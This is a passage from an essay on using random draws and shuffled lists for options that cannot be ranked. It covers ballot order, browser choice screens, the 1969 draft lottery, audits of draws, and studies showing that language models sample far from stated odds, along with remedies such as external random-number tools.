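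People may not rank lotteries last for every good. Shaddy and Shah (2021), in *How to Distribute Scarce Goods and Services*, argue that people choose between markets, queues and lotteries by trying to judge how similar everyone's preferences for the good are. If so, the low ratings for a tutoring lottery may not carry over to concert tickets, where the organizers may have no comparable measure of who needs a seat.

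### Advice that comes from a draw

None of these experiments gave people advice and told them that it had been chosen at random, so they offer only indirect evidence of how people would react to an AI assistant that says "neither career is better for you, so I chose one at random." Such advice should be easier to accept than the result of an allocation lottery, which leaves somebody without a kidney, a tutor or a prize. Someone whose assistant picks between law and art is offered one of two good careers and is free to turn it down.

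However, Meyer and colleagues suggest that people may dislike chance in machine learning because they assume a machine could learn the best answer. Someone who asks an assistant about careers may assume the same and conclude from a random answer that the assistant did not try. In Keren and Teigen's experiments, more people accepted a coin toss when the story made clear that the options were deadlocked. This suggests that people should be more willing to accept a random choice if the assistant first explains the case for each career and why neither is better overall.

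An assistant that draws at random without saying so runs a different risk, because two friends who ask the same question may discover that it recommended law to one and art to the other. Meyer and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Yoonjoo Lee and colleagues, *One vs. Many*, which found that people trusted a model less after seeing it give several conflicting answers. That study used factual information, some of it wrong, and when two factual answers conflict, at least one must be mistaken. Recommending law to one person and art to another need not involve a mistake, but the friends cannot know this unless the assistant has told them about the draw, so they might reasonably trust it less too.

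An assistant could disclose a random choice by saying that it tossed a coin or that it gave both careers an equal chance. Keren and Teigen's results suggest that the second will sound much better to people. It is accurate, but if people accept it partly because they don't notice that it describes a draw, its appeal depends on leaving them less well informed. The assistant could avoid this by saying both: "I gave law and art an equal chance and drew one at random."

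People may react differently to a draw they have asked for. Bouacida and Foucart contrast their own results, in which most people avoided a lottery for a prize, with experiments such as Agranov and Ortoleva's, in which people readily randomize their own choices. Some of the applicants studied by Dwenger and colleagues seem to have left their choice of university to chance on purpose, yet school admissions that involve a lottery have met strong opposition in several European countries.

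Asking for the draw may not explain the difference. In an allocation, people compete for something that half of them will not get, whereas someone randomizing between two universities wants both. The lottery in *Rituals of Reason* gained eleven points when people could choose their own digits, and this effect of control gives some support to the idea that asking matters. An assistant could offer similar control by letting the person call heads or tails. The call does not change the odds with a fair coin, and it makes clear to the person that the answer came from a toss.

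Stakes would probably still matter. Half of Reuter and Messerli's participants rejected flipping a coin to choose where to live for 25 years, even though the choice was entirely their own. A reader who asks for any one of three good novels is unlikely to mind a random answer, but many people who ask about a career will mind, even when they cannot say which career they would prefer.

The case for telling people about a draw is strongest when they have reason to distrust the alternative. Someone who learns that the company behind an assistant earns money from law schools may prefer an open coin toss to a confident recommendation of law. Similarly, Keren and Teigen's students rated the coin toss more favorably when the doctor had a relative on the list, though they still gave it only a middling score. In a simple, direct test, researchers could give everyone the same recommendation between two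 careers they had found hard to rank, and randomly vary whether the assistant presents it as a judgment, discloses that it came from a draw, or draws only after the person asks it to.

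## Random order and random selection in lists

An AI assistant that lists several careers in random order doesn't have to recommend one of them. But one career still has to come first, and readers pay more attention to the top of a list. Random order can even out this advantage across many readers, but not for one person looking at one list.

### What a shuffle equalizes

Suppose an assistant lists art, law and nursing. The first place gets 60 per cent of readers' attention, the second 30 per cent and the third 10 per cent. Alphabetical order would give art 60 per cent every time. If the assistant instead draws one of the six possible orders with equal probability, each career has a one-in-three chance of each place. Its expected exposure is then

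⅓ × 60% + ⅓ × 30% + ⅓ × 10% = 33⅓%.

Under the general rule in *Fairness in Rankings and Recommendations* (2021), an item's expected exposure is found by multiplying the probability that it lands in each place by the attention that place receives, then adding up the results. In an even shuffle, every item is equally likely to land in each place, so all items have the same expected exposure however readers divide their attention. The assistant therefore doesn't need to measure the attention shares, which would take eye-tracking or experiments that swap items, as *Policy Learning for Fairness in Ranking* (2019) explains.

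Each reader still divides their attention unequally, though. Someone who sees law first gives it 60 per cent, and another reader seeing nursing first doesn't change that. The shuffle is neutral before the order is drawn and on average across readers. With 100 readers, each career's average exposure will usually fall between 29 and 37 per cent, and with 10,000 it will usually be within half a percentage point of a third.

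This averaging works only if the assistant draws a new order for each reader. If it draws one order in the morning and uses it all day, the careers still have equal chances before the draw, but one of them gets 60 per cent of every reader's attention that day.

Rotation puts each option in each place equally often without using chance. The assistant lists three careers as art, law, nursing for one reader, law, nursing, art for the next, and nursing, art, law for the third, then repeats the cycle. After every three readers, each career has had each place once. But art comes above law in two of the three lists, whereas under a shuffle each comes above the other half the time. Anyone who knows the current point in the cycle can also predict the next order.

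### Ranking systems that randomize

Computer scientists worked out much of this for search engines and online marketplaces. Singh and Joachims (2018), in *Fairness of Exposure in Rankings*, treated exposure as a scarce resource that a ranking distributes. An applicant's position in a list affects their chance of an interview, and an Airbnb host's position affects their chance of letting a room. A fixed ranking can turn a tiny difference in estimated quality into a large difference in exposure. Singh and Joachims therefore looked for the rankings most useful to readers that keep exposure within chosen fairness limits.

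In *Evaluating Stochastic Rankings with Expected Exposure* (2020), Diaz, Mitra and colleagues defined expected exposure as the average attention an item receives when a system answers the same query repeatedly. They proposed that items with the same grade of relevance should receive the same expected exposure. This requires the system to produce several orders, because any single order puts one of two equally relevant items ahead of the other.

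Recent work often uses a weighted draw called the Plackett–Luce model, as in *Hidden Disparities in Ranking* (2026). The system converts each item's score into a weight and draws the first item with probability proportional to its weight. It then draws each later item the same way from those that remain. *Towards FairRAG* (2026) applies this method to the documents that an AI system retrieves before it writes an answer, with a setting that ranges from an almost fixed order to an almost even spread of exposure. *Exposure-Based Reinforcement Learning to Rank* (2026) describes how to train rankers directly on the exposure they give, for instance by penalizing them when exposure is out of proportion to relevance.

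Randomizing can make results worse by moving a poor item above a good one. *A Theoretical Framework for Risk Analysis of Stochastic Rankers* (2026) models how this risk grows and compares the predictions with systems that produced 100 orders for each query. The risk is absent when no item is better than another, so shuffling suits unranked options particularly well.

However, these methods rely on scores or grades, and a single scale represents unranked options badly. In the small-improvement test, the better-paid legal career (A+) is better than the original one (A), but neither is better or worse than the artistic career (B). If all three have the same grade, an even shuffle will put A above A+ half the time, even though A+ is better. The assistant can avoid this by choosing with equal probability among the three orders that put A+ above A. The table uses the earlier attention shares.

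| Method | Exposure of A+ | Exposure of A | Exposure of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed order: A+, A, B | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Even shuffle of all three | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Weighted draw with weights 2, 1 and 1 | 42% | 29% | 29% |
| Even draw among orders with A+ above A | 50% | 17% | 33% |

The weighted draw still puts A above A+ for a third of readers, and it gives A+ more exposure than art, although neither is better. The last method also gives A+ more exposure than art, but only because it always puts A below A+. Art is equally likely to appear in any of the three places.

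Even this method has a weakness. If the list contained only A+ and B, art would come first half the time. Adding A, which is worse than A+, reduces that chance to a third.

### How the options are counted

The odds in a draw depend on what counts as one option. Suppose a student could take painting, sculpture, printmaking, law or nursing. The assistant could draw evenly among the five courses, or first draw a field and then a course within it.

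| Method | Some art course | Each art course | Law | Nursing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draw among the five courses | 3/5 | 1/5 | 1/5 | 1/5 |
| Draw a field, then a course | 1/3 | 1/9 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

Both methods use equal odds, but art's chance is almost twice as high under one as under the other. Drawing the field first does not clearly correct an unfair advantage for art, because the odds depend on how someone defines the fields. If the assistant grouped law and nursing together as "professions", art would have a chance of one half, and law and nursing a quarter each.

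A technical definition of fairness can settle this without anyone noticing. *Fairness in Rankings and Recommendations* defines a group's exposure as the average exposure of its items. By that measure, an even shuffle of the five courses treats the fields equally, although art receives three fifths of the total exposure. Measured by each field's total, the same shuffle favours art three to one. Neither definition is neutral, and choosing between them requires an argument about what the exposure is for.

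How to count the courses can depend on which differences matter to the student. If they would find painting and sculpture as hard to rank as painting and law, the assistant has good reason to count the courses separately. If they want to go to art school and any of the three art courses would do, the three are closer to a single option. The assistant could ask the student, or put the art courses under one heading and explain that it shuffled the headings.

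When the people who offer the options benefit from being chosen, they also have an incentive to list more of them. If a randomly ordered list contained one course each in art, law and nursing, the college offering art could split its course into three slightly different ones and raise its chance of coming first from 1/3 to 3/5. Apple's *About the browser choice screen in the EU* includes a rule against this, under which only a developer's most downloaded browser is eligible for the list.

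### Ballots

Elections provide some of the best evidence on what random order does. In *Gould v. Grubb*, the California Supreme Court held that it was unconstitutional to assign the best places on the ballot alphabetically. According to the MIT Election Lab's *ballot order effects*, the court wanted every candidate to have an equal chance of appearing first. Since 1975, the state has drawn the letters of the alphabet in random order before each election and listed candidates by the resulting alphabet. For the November 2026 general election, the California Secretary of State (2026) drew H first and U last.

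Freeder, de Benedictis-Kessner and Bernhard (2025), in *Alphabet Soup*, used these draws to measure the advantage of being listed first in 29,076 local elections in California between 1995 and 2021. Candidates at the top of the ballot received 33 per cent of the vote on average, and the others 22.9 per cent. Most of this gap arises because candidates listed first tend to have fewer opponents. Half of the candidates in a two-person race are listed first, but only a tenth of those in a ten-person race. After adjusting for the number of candidates, Freeder and colleagues found that first place added 1.3 to 1.5 percentage points to a candidate's vote and 4.7 to 5.8 points to the probability of winning.

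Being listed first did not help all candidates equally. Among those who did not already hold the office, it added 1.9 points for non-white candidates and 1.2 for white candidates. It made little difference in races for mayor, where voters probably knew more about the candidates. This limits what equal exposure can achieve, because two candidates with the same chance of being listed first may gain different amounts from it.

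Other findings differ on how general the effect is. The MIT Election Lab cites a study of New York City's 1998 Democratic primaries in which candidates in almost 90 per cent of contests did better when listed first than in any other position. It also cites research showing that some candidates in California's general election that year lost votes by appearing first. *Estimating Causal Effects of Ballot Order from a Randomized Natural Experiment* (Ho and Imai, 2008) examined statewide elections in California from 1978 to 2002 and, according to the MIT summary, found an effect in general elections only for minor-party candidates. Voters who know the parties apparently rely less on the order of the names.

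When every voter sees the same ballot order, drawing that order at random still gives one candidate the advantage of first place, and in a close race the draw may decide who wins. California reduces this problem for some offices by rotating the names. In statewide contests, the candidate at the top of the ballot in one State Assembly district goes to the bottom in the next, and everyone else moves up one place. But Kings County's *Random Alphabet Drawing* (2026) states that city, school and special district elections use the random alphabet without rotation.

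A random alphabet also differs from an even shuffle of the candidates, because the draw shuffles letters rather than names. Suppose that Campbell, Carlson and Davis are the only candidates for a school board seat. If D comes before C in the random alphabet, Davis is first. If C comes before D, the order of M and R decides between Campbell and Carlson. Davis therefore has a one-in-two chance of first place, and Campbell and Carlson each have a one-in-four chance, because they share an initial and Davis doesn't. Rotating the names would largely correct the difference, as would an even draw among the three, but this seat has no rotation.

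### Browser choice screens

In December 2009 Microsoft agreed with the European Commission to offer Windows users a choice of web browsers. Microsoft had first proposed listing them alphabetically by maker, but competitors objected that this would give Apple's Safari the best place, as IT World Canada reported. The final agreement required the choice screen to show the five leading browsers in a new random order each time.

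The order was not very random. After a Slovak technology site noticed a pattern, Rob Weir ran Microsoft's code 10,000 times in Internet Explorer, then did the same with a standard method, the Fisher–Yates shuffle (*Doing the Microsoft Shuffle*, 2010). An even shuffle should put each browser in each place about 20 per cent of the time.

| Browser | Microsoft's code: first | Microsoft's code: last | Fisher–Yates: first | Fisher–Yates: last |
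|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome | 26% | 6% | 19% | 20% |
| Firefox | 21% | 12% | 20% | 20% |
| Opera | 21% | 25% | 20% | 21% |
| Safari | 19% | 6% | 20% | 19% |
| Internet Explorer | 13% | 50% | 20% | 20% |

The fault came from using a sorting program to shuffle. Such a program repeatedly compares two items to determine which should come first. Microsoft's code returned a random result for each comparison, so the results could contradict each other, and the final order depended on which comparisons the program happened to make. A Fisher–Yates shuffle in effect draws one of the five browsers at random for one place, one of the remaining four for another, and so on, without comparing them, which makes all 120 orders equally likely.

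Weir thought this was a beginner's mistake, not a plot. The results support this, since Microsoft's own browser came last half the time. The same code produced a different bias in Firefox, where Safari came last 53 per cent of the time. Microsoft soon confirmed to ITPro that it had changed the code.

The European Union's Digital Markets Act brought choice screens to phones in March 2024. Apple shuffles the list of browsers for each user and, since late 2024, has made people scroll through all of it before they choose. Google shows the twelve most popular eligible browsers in each country. At first it shuffled the five most popular among themselves and kept them above the others, so each of the five had a one-in-five chance of first place and the other seven had none. Google planned to shuffle all twelve later.

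Google has also used chance to decide which options appear at all. On an earlier screen for choosing a search engine, it shuffled the five most popular and placed up to seven others below them. If more than seven others qualified, it drew seven at random each time, according to 9to5Google. With fourteen candidates for those places, each would have appeared on half of the screens. A search engine that is not drawn is not shown to that user, which is a bigger loss than appearing near the bottom.

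The clearest evidence on the order of browsers comes from Mozilla's *Can browser choice screens be effective?* (2023), an experiment in which 12,000 people in Germany, Spain and Poland set up a simulated Windows or Android device with the browsers listed in random order. As with ballots, position affected some options much more than others. Chrome lost 7 percentage points when it moved from first place to fourth, or 11 per cent of the people who would otherwise have chosen it. The browsers preset on the devices, Samsung's browser and Microsoft Edge, lost 6 points, or 38 per cent of their share. Firefox and Opera lost less. Mozilla makes Firefox and has an interest in choice screens, but random placement is a sound way to measure the effect of order.

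Studies of the real screens instead measure the effect of making people choose at all. Akesson, Amlani and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Choice Screens on Mobile Browser Usage*, compared Firefox use in the EU and elsewhere. From 15 months after the new rules took effect, EU use was 113 per cent higher on Apple devices and 12 per cent higher on Android than it would otherwise have been. Mozilla supplied the data, and two of the paper's seven authors work there. Vasquez Duque (2025), in *The Magical Number 2 (Minus Two)*, is more sceptical. He estimates that Microsoft's screen reduced Internet Explorer's market share by at most 2 per cent, and that the new screens reduced Chrome's by less than 2.5 per cent.

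These results are compatible, because a browser with one per cent of the market can double its use while barely changing the leader's share. They also suggest that shuffling a list has a limited effect, since most people who already know which browser they want will find it in any position.

### The draft lottery

Like the shuffle that affected which software people saw first on the browser screen, the 1969 US draft lottery was faulty, and it affected who went to war. On 1 December that year, officials in Washington drew capsules containing the 366 possible birthdays to decide the order in which the army would call up young men for service in Vietnam. Men born on 14 September, the first date drawn, received number 1 and would be called first.

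Fienberg (1971), in *Randomization and Social Affairs*, describes how the officials prepared the capsules. They put the January capsules into a box, added February's and pushed the two groups together, then did the same with each later month. This mixed January's capsules with the others eleven times and December's only once. An officer shook the box several times and carried it up and down three flights of stairs. The officials then poured the capsules into a bowl without stirring them, and the people who drew them took most from the top.

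With good mixing, each month's average number should have been close to 183.5, but January's was 201.2 and December's was 121.5. Starr (1997), in *Nonrandom Risk*, shows the same pattern by dividing the year in two. Of the 183 lowest numbers, 109 went to birthdays in the second half of the year and 74 to those in the first half. Chance would produce a split this uneven less than once in 2,000 draws.

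Nobody seems to have planned this. The officer in charge did not know which end of the box he had poured from, and Fienberg notes that turning it round could have put the early months at greater risk instead. Before the draw, a man born in December may have had no reason to think his chances were worse than anyone else's. Stone holds that a lottery is fair when the available evidence supports each result equally, and on that view the draw was not obviously unfair to him. But anyone who knew how the officials had loaded the box could have predicted that neighbouring months would do well or badly together. After the draw, the officials could not show that the mixing had worked.

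The repair drew on advice from the statistician John Tukey. Johnson, Dawes and Conley (2019), in *How Does a Statistician Raise an Army?*, found the testimony that Tukey drafted for a Senate hearing but apparently never gave. Tukey recommended combining several random devices, so that a fault in one would matter less. For example, two people can each toss a coin and let the result depend on whether the coins match. If the coins land heads with probabilities *p* and *q*, the probability of a match is

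½ + ½(2*p* − 1)(2*q* − 1).

The probability that two coins match is exactly ½ if either coin is fair, even if the other has two heads. If both land heads 60 per cent of the time, the probability of a match is 52 per cent, so the bias is 2 percentage points instead of 10. The tosses have to be independent, or the two biases can reinforce each other.

For the next lottery, in July 1970, officials used two rotating cylinders, one with dates and one with numbers. They filled both in an order taken from tables of random numbers, a method similar to one that Jonathan Still, a graduate student, had sent them. Tukey had advised them to test the cylinders with black and white capsules to see how long mixing took. They turned the cylinders for an hour before the draw, then matched each date with a number. Starr compared the two halves of the year and found no sign of bias this time.

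### Checking a draw

Tukey's draft explained that randomness cannot be seen in a single result, because a fair process can produce any order, including one that looks suspicious. In the 1969 lottery, for example, officials also drew the 26 letters of the alphabet to decide the order among men with the same birthday, and only three of the first thirteen letters came from the first half of the alphabet. A fair draw produces a split at least this lopsided, in either direction, about once in 60 times. That is unusual enough to justify checking the device but doesn't show that it was faulty. The case against the birthday draw was much stronger, because its pattern was less likely to arise by chance and matched a known fault in the mixing.

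Software is easier to check than a bowl because an auditor can run it thousands of times. Suppose an assistant puts law above art 55 per cent of the time. A fair shuffle would put law above art at least that often in almost one in five tests of 100 runs, so a test of that size would prove little. With 1,000 runs, this would happen in fewer than one test in a thousand. A person who has seen only one list cannot make this check, which is why Weir suggested that the European Commission should demand regular audits of the orders that Microsoft's users actually saw.

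An auditor should also check how often each option comes above each of the others, as well as how often it comes in each place. Rotation puts every option in each place equally often, but it never uses most of the possible orders. The auditor should run the software on different devices, since Microsoft's code behaved differently in different browsers, and test the complete assistant, since a language model may not follow the order it receives. These checks do not show whether someone left a good option off the list.

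A public draw lets people watch the process. California's Elections Code *Section 13112* (2015) requires officials to put opaque capsules of the same size, weight and texture in a container and shake it vigorously. The state must announce each draw at least ten days ahead and invite observers, including party chairs for the main elections. The state also published a video of the draw for November 2026.

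An assistant that makes a new draw for every reader can't hold a ceremony each time, but it could publish the seed, which is the number a program uses to calculate its random choices. Anyone with the same program, list and seed can repeat the shuffle and check that it gives the same order. This proves that nobody changed the order afterwards, but not that the company chose the seed honestly. If the list had five careers and the company wanted law to come first, it could try one seed after another and would need five attempts on average.

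To prevent this, the company has to fix the list and the program before anyone knows the seed, and it must not control the seed alone. In 1955 Tukey suggested a method for tables of random numbers in which several parties each name a number and the sum determines the starting page. The reader and the company could set the seed this way, but they would have to commit to their numbers before seeing each other's. Otherwise, whoever went last could choose a number that produced the seed they wanted. This is too much trouble for a list of novels, but it may be reasonable when sellers have paid for a place and have a claim to fair treatment.

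### Asking for another draw

A reader who doesn't like the order may ask the assistant to shuffle again. If the list shows every option, the assistant has little reason to refuse. A second shuffle could put a different career first, and comparing the two orders may help the reader notice how much the first one influenced them.

Repeating a draw that selects one option is different, because the reader can stop when they like the result. Suppose someone tosses a coin between law and art, accepts law whenever it comes up, and otherwise tosses again, up to *k* times. The probability that they end with law is

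1 − 1/2*ᵏ*,

which is 50 per cent for one toss, 75 per cent for two and 87.5 per cent for three. By the third toss, the coin is mostly a way of choosing law. This need not be a mistake. The person may have discovered that they want to be a lawyer, like the man in Basel whose coin toss showed him which firm he preferred. But the assistant should then say that the choice was theirs, and not describe law as the winner of a fair draw.

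The company that runs the assistant has less excuse for drawing again. If it discards orders it dislikes or that don't look random enough, the remaining orders no longer have the odds it announced. It should set the conditions for a new draw beforehand, such as a technical failure, and record any result it discards.

A reader who asks for another draw from a random short list often just wants to see more options. If the assistant draws three careers from twelve and then makes a fresh draw from the same twelve, a given career has a 44 per cent chance of appearing at least once. If the second draw uses only the nine careers the reader has not seen, the chance rises to 50 per cent, and after four draws made this way the reader has seen all twelve.

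## Whether AI systems can recognize unranked options and draw between them fairly

Fair draws and shuffled lists suit options that nobody can rank. To use them, an AI assistant must be able to recognize such options and needs a source of randomness that matches the odds it states. Current AI systems have trouble with both.

### Why a system that optimizes misses hard choices

*AI Agents and Hard Choices* (Wang, 2025) separates two problems for AI agents, which are systems that make decisions on somebody's behalf. An agent has the Identification Problem if it cannot tell that two options are unranked, or "incommensurable" in Wang's term. It has the Resolution Problem if, even if it could tell, it could not come to prefer one of them by rethinking its aims, as a person sometimes can. In a version presented at a 2026 conference, Wang argues that all current agents have both problems.

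Many agents with several aims combine them into one score. A self-driving car, for example, gives weights to safety, comfort and progress and takes the path with the best total. Goodman's objection that a single score cannot represent unranked options applies to this method. Wang's example is choosing between a holiday in Lisbon, which is cheaper, and one in Barcelona, which has Gaudí's buildings. The table gives invented scores out of ten and the totals under three pairs of weights, with the affordability weight listed first.

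| Destination | Affordability | Architecture | Total at 60/40 | Total at 50/50 | Total at 40/60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lisbon | 8 | 5 | 6.8 | 6.5 | 6.2 |
| Lisbon, cheaper hotel | 8.5 | 5 | 7.1 | 6.75 | 6.4 |
| Barcelona | 5 | 8 | 6.2 | 6.5 | 6.8 |
| Industrial town | 9 | 1 | 5.8 | 5.0 | 4.2 |

If the criteria are weighted equally, Lisbon and Barcelona tie. A slightly cheaper hotel in Lisbon puts it ahead, but a traveller who cannot rank the two cities would still be undecided.

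Other systems avoid weights and list every undominated option. An option is undominated if no alternative is at least as good in every respect and better in at least one. The industrial town is on that list because it is the cheapest, but few people would find it hard to choose between the town and Barcelona. The list also doesn't distinguish unranked options from equally good ones. A shopper may be exactly indifferent between three apples with four oranges and one apple with seven oranges, and neither bundle dominates the other. Wang accepts that such lists are useful for discarding bad options. Researchers who simulated hundreds of rules for distributing donor livers in the United States used such a list to discard dominated rules, and left the choice among the rest to policymakers.

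An agent's uncertainty about its own output does not reliably show whether its options can be ranked. If a model gives Lisbon and Barcelona a 50 per cent chance each, the choice may be hard, but the cities may also be equally good, or the model may know nothing about them. Language models that are told to choose at random between equivalent options also often put almost all the probability on one of them, so confidence in an answer is poor evidence that the answer is better.

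### Several sets of weights at once

Wang suggests a remedy based on a paper in which Rabinowicz and Alan Hájek compare a person's permissible rankings to jurors in the person's head. An agent could likewise contain an ensemble of scoring models, each with a different permissible set of weights. If every model scores the same option highest, the agent prefers that option. If every model scores the options equally, the agent is indifferent. If different models score different options highest, the agent flags the choice as hard.

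This works well when applied to the table. Lisbon scores higher under the 60/40 model and Barcelona scores higher under the 40/60 model, so the agent flags the choice. The cheaper hotel doesn't remove the flag, because Barcelona still leads by 6.8 to 6.4 under the 40/60 model. Lisbon's affordability score would have to rise above 9.5 for Lisbon to lead under all three models. The industrial town scores below both cities under all three.

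However, the result depends on the range of weights. If the designer allowed only weights between 52/48 and 48/52, every model would favour Lisbon with the cheaper hotel, and the choice would no longer be hard. Wang gives no method for deciding which weights are permissible.

The flag can also appear when a correct set of weights exists but the designers don't know it, because models with different weights disagree in the same way. Wang insists on distinguishing this case, since the proposal assumes that there is no single correct set. But the difference lies in the designers' reasons for including the weights, so it cannot be detected from the agent's output. Wang has not tested whether this conceptual proposal is feasible, and expects it to be slower and more expensive than a single score.

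Wang's main argument concerns AI systems that make decisions themselves and sets aside language models that give advice. A chatbot asked about a holiday in Lisbon or Barcelona predicts text and does not make the choice itself. It can say that the choice is hard and explain why, but Wang doubts that training could make such statements reliable in practice, because few people know the difference between options that are unranked, equal and uncertain, and records of people's behaviour rarely show it.

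This is a reasonable worry about labelling choices in bulk. Even Reuter and Messerli's simple discount question gave results that were hard to interpret. But an adviser talking to the person who has to choose can ask whether a raise would settle the matter for them, so it doesn't have to predict whether people in general can rank law and art.

### Preference data without a "neither"

AI assistants are also trained on forced choices. Annotators see two answers and pick the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict their picks, and further training pushes the assistant towards answers with high predicted scores. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, object that the annotator cannot say the two answers are incomparable. Someone who has to pick anyway may choose one answer today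 and the other tomorrow. Benavoli et al. prove that a machine that assumes every pair has a ranking will model this person as irrational. In the game they study, this can give the machine less reason to leave decisions to that person.

Ordinary behaviour is no more informative, as Goodman's apple pie example showed. Wang adds that someone who books a flight to Lisbon may have preferred it all along, picked it arbitrarily, or talked themselves into preferring it, and the booking looks the same in each case.

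Training can turn arbitrary picks into a firm recommendation. Suppose 100 annotators cannot rank an answer that recommends law and one that recommends art, and 55 of them happen to pick law. A standard reward model would give law an advantage of

ln(55/45) ≈ 0.20.

A common training method then multiplies the odds of the higher-scoring answer by e^(0.20/*β*), where *β* controls how far training can move the assistant from its starting point. If the odds start even and *β* is 0.1, the odds become about 7.4 to 1, and the assistant recommends law 88 per cent of the time, even though none of the annotators thought law was better.

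Letting annotators report a tie would prevent some of this, but a reward model would probably score the two answers as equally good, so the slightest improvement to either would put it ahead. Annotators would need a separate label for unranked answers and the ability to recognize when it applies.

### Why a language model is not a fair coin

An assistant that draws a lottery itself may not follow the odds the user asked for, because training sets the probabilities it draws from. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and a program draws one according to those probabilities. If the model gives "law" 90 per cent, repeated draws will produce "law" about nine times in ten, whatever odds the user requested.

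Several recent tests measure how far models depart from the odds they are given. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, asked GPT-4o to make each kind of random choice 200 times. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models*, gave seven newer models 200 choices between equivalent options and repeated each one 50 times. Ansari (2026), in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, used open models, whose files anyone can download, to calculate the probability of each number directly instead of counting answers. Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, told six models to choose one of two letters with stated probabilities.

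| Request | Model | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number from 1 to 10 | GPT-4o | 7 in 97% of calls | Jang and colleagues |
| Number from 1 to 100 | GPT-4o | 42 in 78% | Jang and colleagues |
| Coin toss | GPT-4o | Heads in 85% | Jang and colleagues |
| Coin toss | GPT 5.1 | Heads in 84% | Zheng and colleagues |
| Coin toss | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Tails in 100% | Zheng and colleagues |
| Number from 1 to 30 | Gemma 3 4B | 17 with a probability of almost 100% | Ansari |
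| One of two letters at even odds | GPT-6 Luna | The letter named in the instruction in 84% | Foster |

Some models' tosses were less biased. Kimi K2.5 gave heads in 36 per cent of its English tosses, and a fair coin would produce a split at least that uneven in about one of every 15 sets of 50 tosses. But the results depended heavily on the language of the request. GPT 5.1 was close to even in Chinese, while Kimi gave the same side in 98 per cent of its Chinese tosses. An assistant tested only in English could therefore be unfair to people who write in another language.

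Drawing with unequal odds is even harder for AI systems. In Foster's test, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash always chose the letter with the higher stated probability, and GPT-6 Luna chose the less likely letter only 6 times in 960. If told to choose law with a probability of two thirds, these models would almost always choose law.

Raising the temperature, the setting that makes a model's output more varied, doesn't solve this. For two possible answers, let *g* be the natural logarithm of the odds in favour of the likelier one at the standard setting of 1. At temperature *T*, its probability is

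1 / (1 + e^(−*g*/*T*)).

Jang and colleagues found values of *g* above 14 for GPT-4o. When *g* is 14, the favourite still has a 99.9 per cent chance of being chosen at the maximum temperature of 2. A 70 to 30 split would require a temperature of about 17.

### How the bias arises

Much of the bias comes from instruction tuning, the training that turns a raw model into an assistant. Ansari compared 15 open models before and after this stage, and all 15 chose numbers less evenly afterward. Each model's score was the share of probability that would have to move to other numbers to make its choices perfectly even, so 0 is perfectly even. For numbers from 1 to 30, Gemma 3 4B went from 0.135 to 0.966, almost the maximum. Before tuning, it gave 17 slightly less than an equal share.

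Jang and colleagues tracked one open model, OLMo 2, throughout its training and found that it became worse at producing stated odds at every stage. Raw models were not reliable either. *Verbalized Sampling*, by Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), attributes part of the general loss of variety to annotators, who tend to prefer familiar text. Training on their choices would then favour typical answers even when nothing is wrong with the others. This cannot be the whole explanation, because Jang and colleagues also found the effect in a model whose published description mentions no training on human preferences.

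Two of the biases would affect a choice from a list of careers. Tuned models almost never choose the lowest or highest number in a range. In Ansari's tests with the numbers from 1 to 5, 3 was the most common choice in 30 of 33 cases. If an assistant numbered five careers and chose one by generating a random number itself, it would usually choose the third and almost never the first or last.

The other bias is towards whichever option is listed first. Foster also had the models play a game against an unnamed opponent. In one version, the two moves were equally good, and the three commercial models chose the move listed first in at least 348 of 360 rounds. A person who asks "law or art?" might therefore get a different answer from someone who asks "art or law?"

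Showing a model its earlier choices makes the totals more even without making the choices random. When Foster asked for ten choices in a row at even odds, five of the six models came close to an even split, but they did it by switching letters between 80 and 99 per cent of the time, compared with half the time for a fair coin. Anyone who had seen one of these models' last answer could usually guess the next. All 48 of one model's sequences contained exactly five of each letter, which fair tosses would do in about 12 of 48. *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (2025) also reports that tuned models avoid repeating a number.

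Nearly all of these tests used letters, numbers and other options meant to be equivalent, so they don't measure how often a model would choose law over art when a person cannot rank them. There is little reason to expect models that cannot treat heads and tails alike to choose more evenly between careers, because they have many more associations with lawyers and artists that could bias the choice.

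### Three remedies

The simplest remedy is to have a tool supply the randomness instead of the model. When Foster gave the models a tool that returned a random number, the average gap between the stated and actual probabilities fell from 16.8 percentage points to 2.1 for Claude Haiku 5.5, from 18.7 to 2.7 for GPT-6 Luna, and from 15.5 to 3.0 for Gemini 3.8 Flash. In samples of that size, even perfectly random draws from the stated probabilities would have shown a gap of about 2.5 points.

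A model with access to the tool may not always use it. All three models used it every time the instructions stated the odds. But in one version of the game, where they had to work out the odds themselves, Gemini used it in only 38 per cent of its decisions. A company could avoid this problem by having ordinary software make the draw and pass the result to the model to report.

Where no such tool is available, *String Seed of Thought* (Misaki and Akiba, 2025) has the model write a random string and calculate its choice from that string. Suppose the model adds up the string's standard character codes and picks law if the total is even and art if it is odd. If it writes "q7Zk", the codes are 113, 55, 90 and 107, which add up to 365, so it picks art.

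Adding up the codes makes small biases cancel. If each code is odd with probability *o*, independently of the others, the probability that the total of *n* codes is even is

½ + ½(1 − 2*o*)ⁿ.

When *o* is 0.6, law has a 40 per cent chance with one character, 49.6 per cent with three, and practically 50 per cent with ten. This is the principle behind Tukey's advice to combine several random devices.

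Misaki and Akiba measured the mismatch between the requested odds and the results in sets of 100 choices. For a fair coin, the method reduced DeepSeek-R1's score from 36 to 3, compared with about 2 for an ordinary random number program. With nine options at unequal odds, it reduced GPT-4o's score from 290 to 34, still well above the program's 14. Small models often got the arithmetic wrong, and some models used only the first character of the string, which brought the bias back. The user also has to trust that the model did not write the string to produce a particular result. A real random number generator is better whenever one is available.

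Zhang and colleagues' method, Verbalized Sampling, prompts a model for several answers and their probabilities. Models are much better at describing probabilities than at choosing according to them. Jang and colleagues tested GPT-4o on five sets of stated odds and found that its average error was 0.52 when it was simply asked for a random choice and 0.03 when it was asked to describe the odds. The lower error is less impressive than it sounds, because the model could largely copy the odds from the prompt. Even when the model describes the odds accurately, something else must still make the draw.

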